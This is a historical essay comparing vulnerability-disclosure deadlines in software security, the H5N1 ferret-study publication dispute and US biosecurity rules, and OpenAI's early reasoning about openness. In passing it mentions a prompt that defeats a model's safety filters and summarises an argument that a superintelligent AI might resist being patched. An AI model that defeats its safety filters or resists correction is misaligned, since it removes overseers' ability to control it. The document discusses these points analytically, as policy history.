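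### Deadlines as a compromise

In June 2000 a hacker who used the name rain forest puppy posted a set of rules called RFPolicy to Bugtraq. In the announcement, *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (2000), rain forest puppy complained that software makers kept saying they had never had a chance to respond, or that there was an "unwritten" standard for how much notice they should get. RFPolicy put a standard in writing, and a second version, *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (rain forest puppy, 2000), followed in October after more than 400 suggestions from readers. It gave a maker five working days to reply to a report, but did not require a fix in that time. A maker that stayed in touch at least every five working days could expect the researcher to wait. If the maker ignored the report, the researcher would publish.

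CERT changed its rules in the same month. *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000) announced that from 9 October CERT would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, except in unusual cases. The hackers and CERT now both accepted a limited delay before publication. Government Technology reported that CERT still refused to publish code showing how to exploit a flaw.

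RFPolicy also influenced a 2002 draft standard for "responsible disclosure". Steven Christey, who co-wrote the draft, said in *it's all about timing* (2002) that much of it was based on RFPolicy. He had little to gain by crediting a pseudonymous hacker, so his statement is better evidence than a tribute to somebody famous would be.

The word "responsible" annoyed many researchers because it implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible. In July 2010 Microsoft dropped it in favour of "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), by the security strategist Katie Moussouris, kept the principle of waiting for a patch but allowed earlier publication once attacks had begun. Her colleague Mike Reavey said it was the same practice "just renamed", according to Computerworld's *Drop 'responsible' from bug disclosures, Microsoft urges*.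 The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had already removed "responsible" from the title of a draft standard on how makers should receive reports of flaws and tell the public about them. It published the standard in 2014 as ISO/IEC 29147.

Microsoft's version left the timing largely to the software's maker. Google's researchers had worked that way for more than a decade when Google launched Project Zero on 15 July 2014 (Evans, 2014, *Announcing Project Zero*). The team hunts for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. It later recalled that under the earlier approach many fixes took over six months and some never came (Project Zero, 2019). Project Zero gave every maker 90 days to fix a flaw.

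The 90-day rule soon led to a public quarrel between Google and Microsoft over a flaw in Windows. The flaw was in how Windows handles user profiles when someone logs on, according to Naked Security (2015), a news site run by the security company Sophos. Project Zero had reported it to Microsoft on 13 October 2014, according to The Verge's *Microsoft criticizes Google for bug disclosure approach*. Microsoft asked Google to wait until Tuesday 13 January 2015, its regular monthly patch day, when it planned to release a fix. The 90 days ran out on Sunday 11 January, and Google published the flaw that day with sample code.

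In Microsoft's *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015), Chris Betz called the decision a "gotcha" that put customers at risk. He argued that most customers cannot protect themselves until they get a patch. He also wrote that, before a fix arrives, attackers exploit almost none of the flaws reported privately but far more of those published early. Betz gave no figures, and the comparison is not quite fair, because attacks that use a secret flaw are harder to notice and researchers sometimes publish early because attacks have already begun.

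Google kept its deadline but relaxed it a month later. Google (2015) moved deadlines that fell on weekends and holidays to the next working day, and offered 14 extra days to any maker that had scheduled a patch within that time. Microsoft would have had its two days under these terms. Google also reported that makers had fixed 85 percent of 154 flaws within 90 days, and 95 percent of the 73 flaws both reported and fixed since October. The second figure is inflated because it leaves out recent flaws that were still unfixed.

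Google described 90 days as a middle-of-the-road choice. CERT allowed 45 days, Yahoo allowed 90, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws from researchers, allowed 120. Nothing about software requires exactly 90 days, so an AI company that held back a model for 90 days would probably have borrowed the number from software security, although three months is also a common period in business.

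The deadline is now getting shorter. In November 2026 Project Zero announced that it would cut its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) attributed the change to AI helping attackers find and exploit flaws much faster. Three days later, Anthropic cut its window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). CERT has kept its 45-day deadline. In Europe, the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of connected products to have a coordinated disclosure policy, with full compliance due in December 2027, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*.

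### One disclosure, step by step

Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page lists a flaw in macOS, the operating system on Apple's computers, that the team reported on 30 October 2026. Under the rules in force on that date, the process runs as follows:

1. A researcher finds the flaw and writes a technical description, usually with a short piece of code that demonstrates it.
2. Project Zero sends the report to Apple alone and sets a deadline 90 days later, on 28 January 2027.
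3. Within about a week, Project Zero publicly lists the maker, the product and the two dates, without any technical details. Willis (2025) introduced this step as a trial, mainly to alert companies that build products on other companies' code.
4. Apple's engineers reproduce the flaw, look for it in other products, write a patch and test it. Testing can take longer than writing the patch, because a bad update to a widely used system could break millions of computers.
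5. Apple releases the patch with a public advisory, which identifies the flaw by a standard reference number and usually credits the finder.
6. Project Zero publishes its full report 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it.

Project Zero's *90+30 policy* includes an example of a patch that arrives on day 47. For the macOS flaw, this would be 16 December, and the details would become public on 15 January. If Apple had no patch by 28 January, Project Zero would publish the details anyway, unless Apple promised to release one within the next 14 days. If attackers were already using the flaw, Apple would have seven days instead of 90.

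A researcher who cannot get an answer from a software maker can go to CERT, now called CERT/CC. It tries to contact the maker and helps notify other companies whose products contain the same code. It normally plans to make the vulnerability public 45 days after its first attempt at contact.

Few people learn about a flaw before it is made public, and those who do can do something about it. Project Zero usually refuses requests to share reports with other affected organizations, because it has found that wider sharing leads to leaks and slower patches. Microsoft shares somewhat more widely and may pass details to antivirus makers once attacks have begun.

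### What the practice assumes

This routine makes sense if someone can patch the flaw. The delay gives the maker time to prepare a fix, and publication afterwards does limited harm because many users have installed the fix. Where a patch is hard to make, researchers usually wait longer. Project Zero held back details of Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors, for 216 days. It extended its deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases up to July 2025, and it eventually published all ten. If a maker says it will not fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the report, reasoning that a maker who denies something is a security problem has no grounds for asking anyone to keep it secret.

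There must also be a known party who can make the patch. This is usually the company that wrote the program, but some flaws affect many companies. In October 2001, researchers in Oulu, Finland, found a flaw in code that many products shared and decided not to publish it because the problem was so large. CERT coordinated the fixes, and Schneier's newsletter Crypto-Gram reported that publication took a long time because so many companies made the affected products. Even so, CERT could list the companies it had to call.

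Finally, the practice assumes a fair chance that attackers will find the flaw on their own. If they had no chance of finding it, a deadline would only create danger. But suppose there is a 2 percent chance each month that an attacker will find a certain flaw. Over three months the chance is about 6 percent. If the maker does nothing for two years, it rises to 38 percent, and users will have had no warning. A deadline that gets most flaws fixed within three months is therefore worth the risk of occasionally publishing one without a patch.

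Nobody can measure this chance well, because attackers do not report what they find. Project Zero believes rediscovery is common enough to justify its policy, and it points to its results. By July 2025 makers had fixed 95.5 percent of its 2,131 reported flaws under deadline. This shows that makers can usually meet a deadline, but not how quickly they would have acted without one. Google had earlier seen fixes take more than six months, which suggests they would have been slower.

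The practice therefore justifies delay and telling some people before others, but its default is eventual publication. Academic computer science has adopted much the same position. Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024), in *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research*, quote a leading security conference that considers 45 to 90 days' notice ethical and reserves longer delays for exceptional situations. They add that researchers should sometimes delay publishing their results until people have dealt with the underlying problem.

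### What an AI developer could borrow

An AI developer could borrow much of this. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, argued that delaying a release might help substantially if it gave people time to build defences, as it does in computer security. For example, a developer with a model that imitates voices could warn banks that identify customers by voice, give them three months to change their systems and then publish. It could also describe the model in a paper but withhold the weights, much as CERT described flaws without publishing attack code. Announcing the release date in advance would make it awkward for the developer to change its mind.

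Coordinated disclosure also works almost unchanged for many flaws in an AI product. Suppose someone finds a prompt that defeats the safety filters of a model on a company's servers. The company can try to fix the filters, the finder knows whom to tell, and other people may well find the same prompt. These are good reasons to report the prompt privately, but they have no bearing on whether the company should have released the model.

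The 90-day rule gives no reason to withhold a general-purpose model for which no patch exists. A software flaw is a mistake that can be removed to improve the program, but a language model writes convincing fraudulent emails with the same ability it uses to write honest ones. Filters cannot replace a patch once the model's weights are public. The remaining defences are run by banks, email providers, schools and many others, too many for any equivalent of CERT to contact. In 2020 Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe of FHI warned against assuming that lessons from software flaws apply to AI research.

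A developer who followed the software rules but had no patch to wait for would set a date and publish then. Of these rules, Schneier's exception for critical systems comes closest to an argument for withholding something indefinitely. It covers a specific flaw that is hard to fix and would cause serious harm, so it would apply to a model only if the developer could show a comparable danger. Schneier wrote it in 2001, ten years before Bostrom published *Information Hazards*. By then, security researchers had also noticed something like Bostrom's attention hazard. RFPolicy warned that announcing a flaw without details was futile, because other researchers would find it. Programmers could therefore have encountered such ideas without ever hearing of FHI.

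The incentives are different too. In software, an outsider usually finds the flaw and uses the deadline to pressure a maker who would prefer silence. An AI developer deciding about its own model is both the finder and the maker, and it may profit from keeping the model closed. Whittlestone and Ovadya worried that laboratories could use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves, which is close to what the full-disclosure movement had accused software companies of doing. AI would also be adopting delay from the opposite starting point, since security researchers began with secrecy and fought for publication, while AI researchers were already publishing most of their work.

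### Security researchers in AI before 2019

A few people had brought experience of software security into AI by 2018. The clearest cases are Bobby Filar and Peter Eckersley, who both helped write that year's report on malicious uses of AI. Filar worked at the security company Endgame. Eckersley was chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, where he had worked on encrypting web traffic. He then moved to the Partnership on AI, which AI companies had set up to discuss good practice, and co-wrote a 2019 piece for it on when to publish high-stakes AI research.

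Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the same year it launched Project Zero, so it had expertise in both AI and software security. But sharing an owner is weak evidence that Project Zero advised anyone on releasing models. Project Zero and DeepMind's best-known joint project, an AI system called Big Sleep that looks for software flaws, came after 2019.

These connections show that AI researchers could have learned about coordinated disclosure from people who knew it well, but not that a security specialist had any part in deciding whether a laboratory released a model. The malicious-use report also complicates the comparison between software security and FHI, because its lead author, Miles Brundage, was at FHI when it came out. An AI developer who took the idea of delayed disclosure from that report would have learned it from both FHI and security researchers.

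## The H5N1 influenza papers of 2011 and 2012

Biologists who discover something dangerous usually have no quick fix, since a vaccine against a new virus takes months at best to make and distribute. Their decision about whether to publish is therefore closer to an AI developer's problem than to a software maker's. Their fiercest argument about publishing such discoveries was over two bird flu papers in 2011 and 2012.

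### A list of dangerous experiments

In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they had discussed the safety concerns. They settled on guidelines the following February at the Asilomar Conference in California. They were worried mainly about accidents, and they held back from doing experiments rather than from publishing results.

Deliberate misuse became a bigger worry in 2001, when an Australian team trying to control mouse populations published a paper on a modified mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) explains that critics worried a similar change might let smallpox, a related virus, escape its vaccine. The Australian government considered publication safer, partly because another group might otherwise make the same change to a contagious virus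 without realizing the danger.

That October, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to several American public figures. Congress then asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, how to identify and regulate biology that terrorists could misuse, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. The geneticist Gerald Fink chaired the panel. Its 2004 report, usually called the Fink report, listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved close scrutiny, including making a vaccine ineffective, making a pathogen more virulent or transmissible, and changing which species it infects.

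The Fink report also called for a national advisory board, and in 2005 the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), whose members came from biology, medicine, law and national security. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, managed it. The first two papers the NSABB reviewed were about reviving the Spanish flu virus of 1918, and it recommended publishing both in full. Paul Keim, the microbiologist who chaired the board during the bird flu dispute, later had some regrets about that recommendation.

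In 2007 the board proposed that researchers check their own and their colleagues' projects early for possible misuse. The government did little with the proposal because scientists resisted new procedures. When the bird flu papers arrived four years later, a list of dangerous experiments existed, but nobody had the job of checking projects against it.

### The ferret studies and the reversal

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but it has killed around 60 percent of those with confirmed infections. Health officials feared it might evolve to spread easily from person to person. In 2006 an NIH panel made research on this possibility a priority, and NIH later funded studies by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, with laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo. Robert Webster, a virologist on the panel, recalled that it paid close attention to preventing accidents but that concerns about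 misuse "didn't really surface".

Both teams made altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use because flu affects them and people in somewhat similar ways. Fouchier altered H5N1 itself, while Kawaoka put part of it into a milder flu virus. Until then, nobody had known whether H5N1 could spread this way between mammals. The answer was useful to anyone preparing for a pandemic, but the papers also explained how to make such a virus.

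Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had submitted his to *Nature*. Ehrlich, a retired judge who was a member of the NSABB, wrote in *H5N1* (2014) that White House security staff saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to the health department, which asked the board for advice.

On 12 October couriers began delivering the manuscripts to eight board members, with instructions to destroy them after the review. The rest of the board soon joined in. Over five and a half weeks the members exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. On 21 November they recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Approved scientists and health officials would still receive everything.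 The government announced this non-binding advice on 20 December.

The board members later called their recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) contains their explanation and other official statements from the dispute. The members had agreed unanimously that the potential harm of full publication was unusually large and exceeded the benefits. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, was very uncomfortable with redaction at first but decided that the experiments were too easy to repeat.

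On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment to allow time for discussion. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted papers under tight security. The group wanted the pause to continue but favoured publishing both papers in full, after a safety review and an effort to explain the work to the public.

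The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of the two papers. The government issued its policy on dual-use research of concern on the first day. On the second, the board reversed its earlier advice, voting unanimously to recommend full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some corrections. The health secretary and the director of NIH agreed in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

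The majority gave its reasons in the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). It thought the revised papers did not give enough information to make a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. It also thought that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains in nature. The researchers had also explained in Geneva that their viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's virus still appeared as dangerous as natural H5N1, and that his paper could help someone misuse it soon. They also doubted that health officials had the means to use the information quickly.

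New information probably explains the vote on Kawaoka's paper. CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) reported that his hybrid virus had killed none of the ferrets, and no member voted against publishing the paper. The new information explains the vote on Fouchier's paper less well, because according to Keim, even the 12 members who supported publication were uneasy about how dangerous the virus was.

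Some critics suspected pressure from NIH, which had paid for the research, managed the board and funded some of its members. Michael Osterholm, a public-health researcher on the board, complained in a letter that the presentations at the March meeting were one-sided and designed to favour publication. Another member, the virologist Michael Imperiale, admitted that he had thought about the risk of offending his funder but said he had voted according to his conscience. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that funded the work, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous". This evidence shows a conflict of interest but not that it changed anyone's vote. A simpler explanation is that by March the board could no longer choose the option it had preferred in November.

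### Why redaction failed

Under the November plan, somebody had to decide who could read the full papers, send them securely and make sure readers did not pass them on. No system for doing this existed, and the WHO group could not see how to create one quickly because national laws differed. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, told the board that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws were further obstacles.

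The people who most needed the information were also numerous and scattered. In a country with H5N1 in its poultry, the health ministry, veterinary service and testing laboratories would all need the list of mutations to watch for, and each additional reader would make a leak more likely.

Redaction also caused diplomatic trouble. In 2011, after years of negotiation, the WHO's member states had agreed on rules for sharing flu viruses and the benefits of studying them. Countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, had reason to see redaction as the United States withholding information about a virus that was harming them. If they stopped sharing samples in response, everyone would find it harder to detect a pandemic early.

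Redaction also might not have kept the information secret. Both teams had used familiar methods, so some WHO participants thought a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* quotes Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who had opposed funding the research. He said that much of the information was already public and that the rest would probably leak, because "information that's not born classified can't be reborn as classified".

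The board therefore had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Keim and several other members later said they would still have preferred controlled access. The board also expected more such papers soon, so it urged the government to build a system for sharing sensitive findings selectively. Its reversal is thus weak evidence that the members had changed their minds about the value of withholding details.

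An AI developer that offers API access has much of what the NSABB lacked, because it can cut off a user later, whereas a method can't be withdrawn from a scientist who has learned it. But a developer that sends weights to approved researchers has the same problem as the NSABB, because it can't cut off their access later.

Lewis and colleagues describe a later case in which scientists did withhold the details. In 2013 researchers reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralize. They asked to publish without its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no antitoxin was available. Withholding the sequence also limited the number of laboratories that could work on an antitoxin. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the bacterium, they found that an existing antitoxin worked, which the secrecy had made harder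 to discover.

### US policy from 2012 to 2026

The policy of 29 March 2012 applied to projects that involved both one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and one of seven kinds of experiment, which were much like those in the Fink report. For these projects, federal agencies had to judge whether someone could directly misuse the results to do serious harm, and agree with the researchers on how to reduce the risk, for example by changing the experiment or planning in advance how to publish it. If that was not enough, an agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the research or stop funding it.

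Fauci said that NIH had found fewer than ten projects that needed further risk management under the policy. Ebright praised the requirement to review proposals before the work began but pointed out that no independent body would check the agencies' decisions.

The government went further in October 2014 and paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The pause covered work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. It ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing such proposals before funding them. A 2024 policy brought dual-use research and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential under one set of rules.

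These rules did not last long. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to end federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, and in July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the earlier frameworks. It prohibits federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven dangerous outcomes, if the consequences for society could be seriously harmful. These outcomes are nearly the same as the seven in the 2012 policy, so the Fink panel's approach has survived several changes of rules. However, the new policy drops the list of pathogens and covers any harmful biological agent.

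A single independent body must review research that might produce one of these outcomes, which partly answers Ebright's complaint. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy only advises journal editors to consider stricter review for risky manuscripts.

The American Society for Microbiology (2026) objected that the definitions were so broad they would impede work on infectious disease. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November. NIH told researchers in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects it had already identified as potentially dangerous would stay paused until it had its own rules.

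The 2026 policy is much more permissive about AI. It applies when someone proposes to make a dangerous organism that they designed on a computer. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including building a model or using one to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

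Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had signed an open letter the month before, asking Congress to require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and keep records. Both the letter and the White House policy focus on the point where a design becomes a physical organism, and neither would require a developer to withhold a model.

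### What biology offers AI developers

The dispute was a good argument for reviewing dangerous work early. David Relman, a microbiologist on the NSABB who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the board had to discuss the issue "at the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute". By then the scientists had done the work and wanted credit for it. An AI company that waits until after training a model to consider misuse is in a similar position, because it has already spent the money and wants to sell the model. It could instead decide before training which abilities would make it delay a release.

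It could also ask outsiders to make the judgment. Ehrlich wanted to replace the NSABB with an independent commission, in which the agency that funded a piece of research would have only a limited role in discussing it. The conflict of interest is usually greater in AI, where the company that would profit from a release also decides whether it is safe.

Lists of dangerous experiments tell reviewers what to look for, but Lewis and colleagues warn that hazardous work can fall outside any list. This is a particular difficulty with a general-purpose language model, which may help a user do something on the list even if its developer has no such aim. A developer could borrow the Fink panel's approach by testing whether a model gives substantial help with each kind of dangerous work.

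Control through funding transfers poorly to AI. A biologist who depends on NIH grants has to take the agency's rules seriously, but large AI companies pay for their own models. Even in biology, the 2026 policy only encourages institutions without federal money to adopt similar procedures, and the government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research.

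Biology is also a weak precedent for withholding something permanently. In March 2012 the NSABB said it supported unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to cause significant harm in the near term, or the risks were so great that no benefit could justify them. The board did say that Fouchier should leave out any additional information that would enable someone to make a virus both highly lethal and airborne. But in its most famous attempt at restraint, both papers were eventually published with their methods. An AI developer that knew only the recommendation of December 2011 might think that biologists had established a norm of redaction, but the whole episode is mostly a precedent for delay and review.

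### Whether biosecurity influenced FHI

The H5N1 papers cannot have given Bostrom the idea for *Information Hazards*. He published it in 2011, the year the dispute began, but he had already discussed biology in his 2009 draft, nearly two years before Fouchier spoke in Malta.

Older work on biosecurity may well have contributed to Bostrom's 2009 draft. By then the mousepox paper was eight years old and the Fink report was five. Bostrom warned in the draft that DNA synthesis machines were improving while the genomes of several deadly viruses, including Spanish flu, were public. He also cited a 2008 chapter on biosecurity by Ali Nouri and Christopher Chyba, from a book he had co-edited. This is strong evidence that he knew the field, but biology was only one of his sources. He gave nuclear weapons at least as much attention, and he also discussed blackmail and spoilers for football matches.

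The work on the unilateralist's curse draws more clearly on biology. Bostrom and colleagues began their 2016 paper with imaginary scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV and disagree about whether to publish, until one of them mentions it at a conference. Their examples of how to prevent such mistakes include Asilomar and a 2003 agreement among scientific journals to screen papers for dangerous information. The paper was partly an explanation of why existing practices in biology made sense.

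There is little evidence that FHI influenced the NSABB's decisions. When the board's members defended redaction in January 2012, they cited the Fink report, a later National Research Council report, the board's own strategy and papers on the Asilomar period, but not Bostrom. Their plan to publish the conclusions but withhold the methods resembles his distinction between an idea hazard and a data hazard. A member could have heard of his paper without citing it, but they had plenty of older material to work from, so their decision is easy to explain without his influence.

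FHI's influence on biosecurity is easier to see after 2012, and it consists mostly of vocabulary. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* cites both Bostrom and the Fink report, and applies Bostrom's term "information hazard" to the mousepox, H5N1 and botulinum cases. Four of its five authors, including Sandberg, worked at FHI, and the fifth, Gigi Gronvall, was at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The paper recommends anticipating hazards before doing the research, estimating how much the results would help good and bad actors, and disclosing the results in the way that most disadvantages bad actors.

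Their most useful argument is that the danger of a fact depends on who might misuse it. If the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated states, publishing something easy to discover does little harm, because those states probably know it or soon will. If there are many unskilled attackers, the same fact may help them with a step beyond their own abilities. They also treated nature as a kind of adversary in the H5N1 case, since secrecy that hinders terrorists also hinders the people watching for natural outbreaks.

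The paper came out in November 2018, about three months before OpenAI announced GPT-2. It is about biology and gives no advice on releasing AI models, but a developer could easily apply its argument about unskilled attackers to a chatbot. A developer could also have learned from the flu dispute without reading anything by FHI, because newspapers and the two leading scientific journals had covered it for months.

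FHI's term "information hazard" has since become common in biosecurity. *Governing biotechnology to provide safety and security* (2023) and *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (2024) both use it. The US government's 2026 policy includes "an information hazard" among the harms that can make research too dangerous to fund. That is good evidence that Bostrom's phrase spread, but the seven outcomes that trigger the ban derive from the Fink report, which came out before FHI existed.

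## OpenAI's turn away from openness, 2016 to 2018

OpenAI is a good case for studying FHI's influence on an AI developer because its founders first promised to share their work, and a lawsuit has since made many of their private emails public. They announced the laboratory on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit co-chaired by Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone". Less than two and a half years later, OpenAI announced that it expected to publish less.

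Altman had been more cautious in private. In June 2015 he wrote to Musk that they would have an ongoing conversation about what to open-source and what to keep back. On 20 November he proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Musk criticized other parts of the plan in his reply, but not this one. The founders were considering some form of release restraint before OpenAI existed.

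### The emails of 2 January 2016

On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis of DeepMind sent Musk an email with the subject line "congrats on the falcon 9". Hassabis wrote that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem, and that OpenAI's approach might increase the risk to the world. He linked to *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay Scott Alexander had published two weeks earlier on his blog Slate Star Codex, to explain some of the more obvious reasons. He asked to hear Musk's counterarguments.

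Within minutes Musk forwarded the message to Altman and two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied the same morning. He summarized the essay's worry that if AI improves very suddenly, and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, sharing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build an unsafe one. He wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He took the "Open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and thought OpenAI did not have to share the science. He still considered sharing everything the right strategy in the short term and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later, less than an hour after Hassabis had written to him.

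OpenAI published Sutskever's reply in March 2024 while defending itself against Musk, who had sued it for abandoning its original mission. Simon Willison's Weblog (2024) quoted the reply on 6 March, when the name of the essay's sender was still secret. Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) reproduces the version from the trial record, which names Hassabis. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, so its verdict does not settle what the founders had promised. Both sides had reasons to release the documents that helped them, and there may be others that would change this account, but Sutskever wrote his reply eight years before the lawsuit.

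### Alexander's argument and its debt to Bostrom

Alexander began his essay with an invented history of the atomic bomb. In it, well-meaning people in 1920 worry that one country will monopolize the bomb, so they design one that anybody can build from the parts of a Model T engine. If the builder makes a mistake, the bomb destroys a hemisphere. The designers mail the instructions to every household in the world, and within a week both hemispheres have been destroyed.

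Levy had asked Musk and Altman what would happen if a "Dr. Evil" used their AI. Alexander thought careless people were the bigger problem, and described a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral will win any fair race because skipping the safety work is faster. The hope is that the best researchers will join Dr. Good and give him a lead. But if Dr. Good publishes his designs, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on the AI while Dr. Good is still testing, so openness would let the most careless person in the world decide when the AI is first used.

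This argument assumes a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from well below human intelligence to far above it in perhaps weeks. Alexander thought this plausible because evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to early humans with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons, so a small improvement in intelligence might make an enormous practical difference. The argument also assumes that such a system would be hard to control. Google can patch Google Maps when it directs someone over a cliff, but a machine more capable than its makers might resist being patched.

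Alexander conceded that if takeoff is slow and control is easy, OpenAI's plan makes sense, because the main danger would then be a company or government that owned the only powerful AI. He considered this danger much smaller than extinction. He pointed out that people had once feared Microsoft would take over the internet, but then Apple and Google outcompeted it. He ended by saying he hoped OpenAI's leaders had a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly. Altman had proposed something like this a month before.

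The framework of the Slate Star Codex essay comes largely from Bostrom, as Alexander acknowledged. He introduced the race between the two doctors as "a more Bostromian view", attributed the worry about hard takeoff to "Bostrom et al" and sent readers to *Superintelligence* for the full arguments. Bostrom had not invented all of it. The name Dr. Good refers to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote about machines surpassing people in the 1960s, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued for a hard takeoff years before Bostrom's book. The case against open-sourcing AI, including the long discussion of monopolies, appears to be mostly Alexander's own. He concluded that AI should be no more open source than nuclear weapons, a position much less favourable to openness than that of Bostrom's paper on the subject.

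Sutskever probably did not take his position from Bostrom's paper, although the two are very close. Bostrom favoured openness in the short and medium term and suggested that a project might close later. FHI issued the paper as a technical report in 2016, but the earliest clear sign of it in circulation is a link in O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016) on 4 May, four months after the emails. Sutskever could have heard the idea earlier from someone who had seen a draft, such as Hassabis, who commented on the paper at some point, but there is no sign of this. More likely, he and Bostrom both started from the argument about a race and noticed that the dangerous stage was still some way off.

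### What the emails show about influence

Sutskever's reply is much better evidence than a press release because he wrote it privately, years before OpenAI had a model worth withholding, and reasoned from an existential-risk argument to a conclusion about publishing. The view lasted at least until 21 March 2016, when Brockman sent Musk a draft answer for a fact-checker at *Wired*. Brockman wrote that giving research away was best in the short term but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved the draft.

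But it is not conclusive evidence that the essay changed a release decision, because OpenAI went on publishing. Altman had already wanted the board to control dangerous releases, so Sutskever may only have been stating a view that the founders shared. The founders could also have learned of Bostrom's ideas elsewhere, and Alexander believed that several of them had read Bostrom.

The emails are also stronger evidence for the influence of the existential-risk community than for that of FHI. Some invented numbers can illustrate the difference. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that an email like Sutskever's would turn up if existential-risk arguments helped to shape OpenAI's plan to become less open, and a 5 percent chance if they did not. Finding it would raise the odds that they did from even to 6 to 1, or 86 percent. The narrower claim is that FHI made a difference that the rest of the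 community would not have made without it. The chance of finding an email about an essay based on Bostrom's book might again be 30 percent if that claim is true, but still 20 percent if it is false, because *Superintelligence* was the best-known statement of these arguments and people would have cited it anyway. Finding the email would then raise the odds only from even to 3 to 2, or 60 percent.

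Sutskever's remark about recruitment is probably sincere, since it does not flatter OpenAI, and it fits what the other founders were writing. Musk had told Altman in December that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent, and Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's recruits massive counteroffers. Recruitment explains why OpenAI published at first, but not why it planned to stop. The only reason Sutskever gave for stopping was safety. A commercial motive would have been odd in January 2016, when OpenAI was a nonprofit with nothing to sell, although it already saw DeepMind as a rival.

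Some people who worried about existential risk favoured openness. Musk and Altman had defended it partly because they thought many AIs would be safer than a single all-powerful one. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (August 2016) listed OpenAI's launch, Alexander's essay and Bostrom's paper as parts of one debate, and observed that people who worked on AI safety disagreed about openness. So although OpenAI's founders took Bostrom seriously, that alone does not explain why they became less open.

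### The malicious-use report

Alexander and Sutskever worried that somebody would build an unsafe superintelligence. AI developers who withhold models today mostly cite misuse, such as fraud or cyberattacks, which is a different argument with a partly different history.

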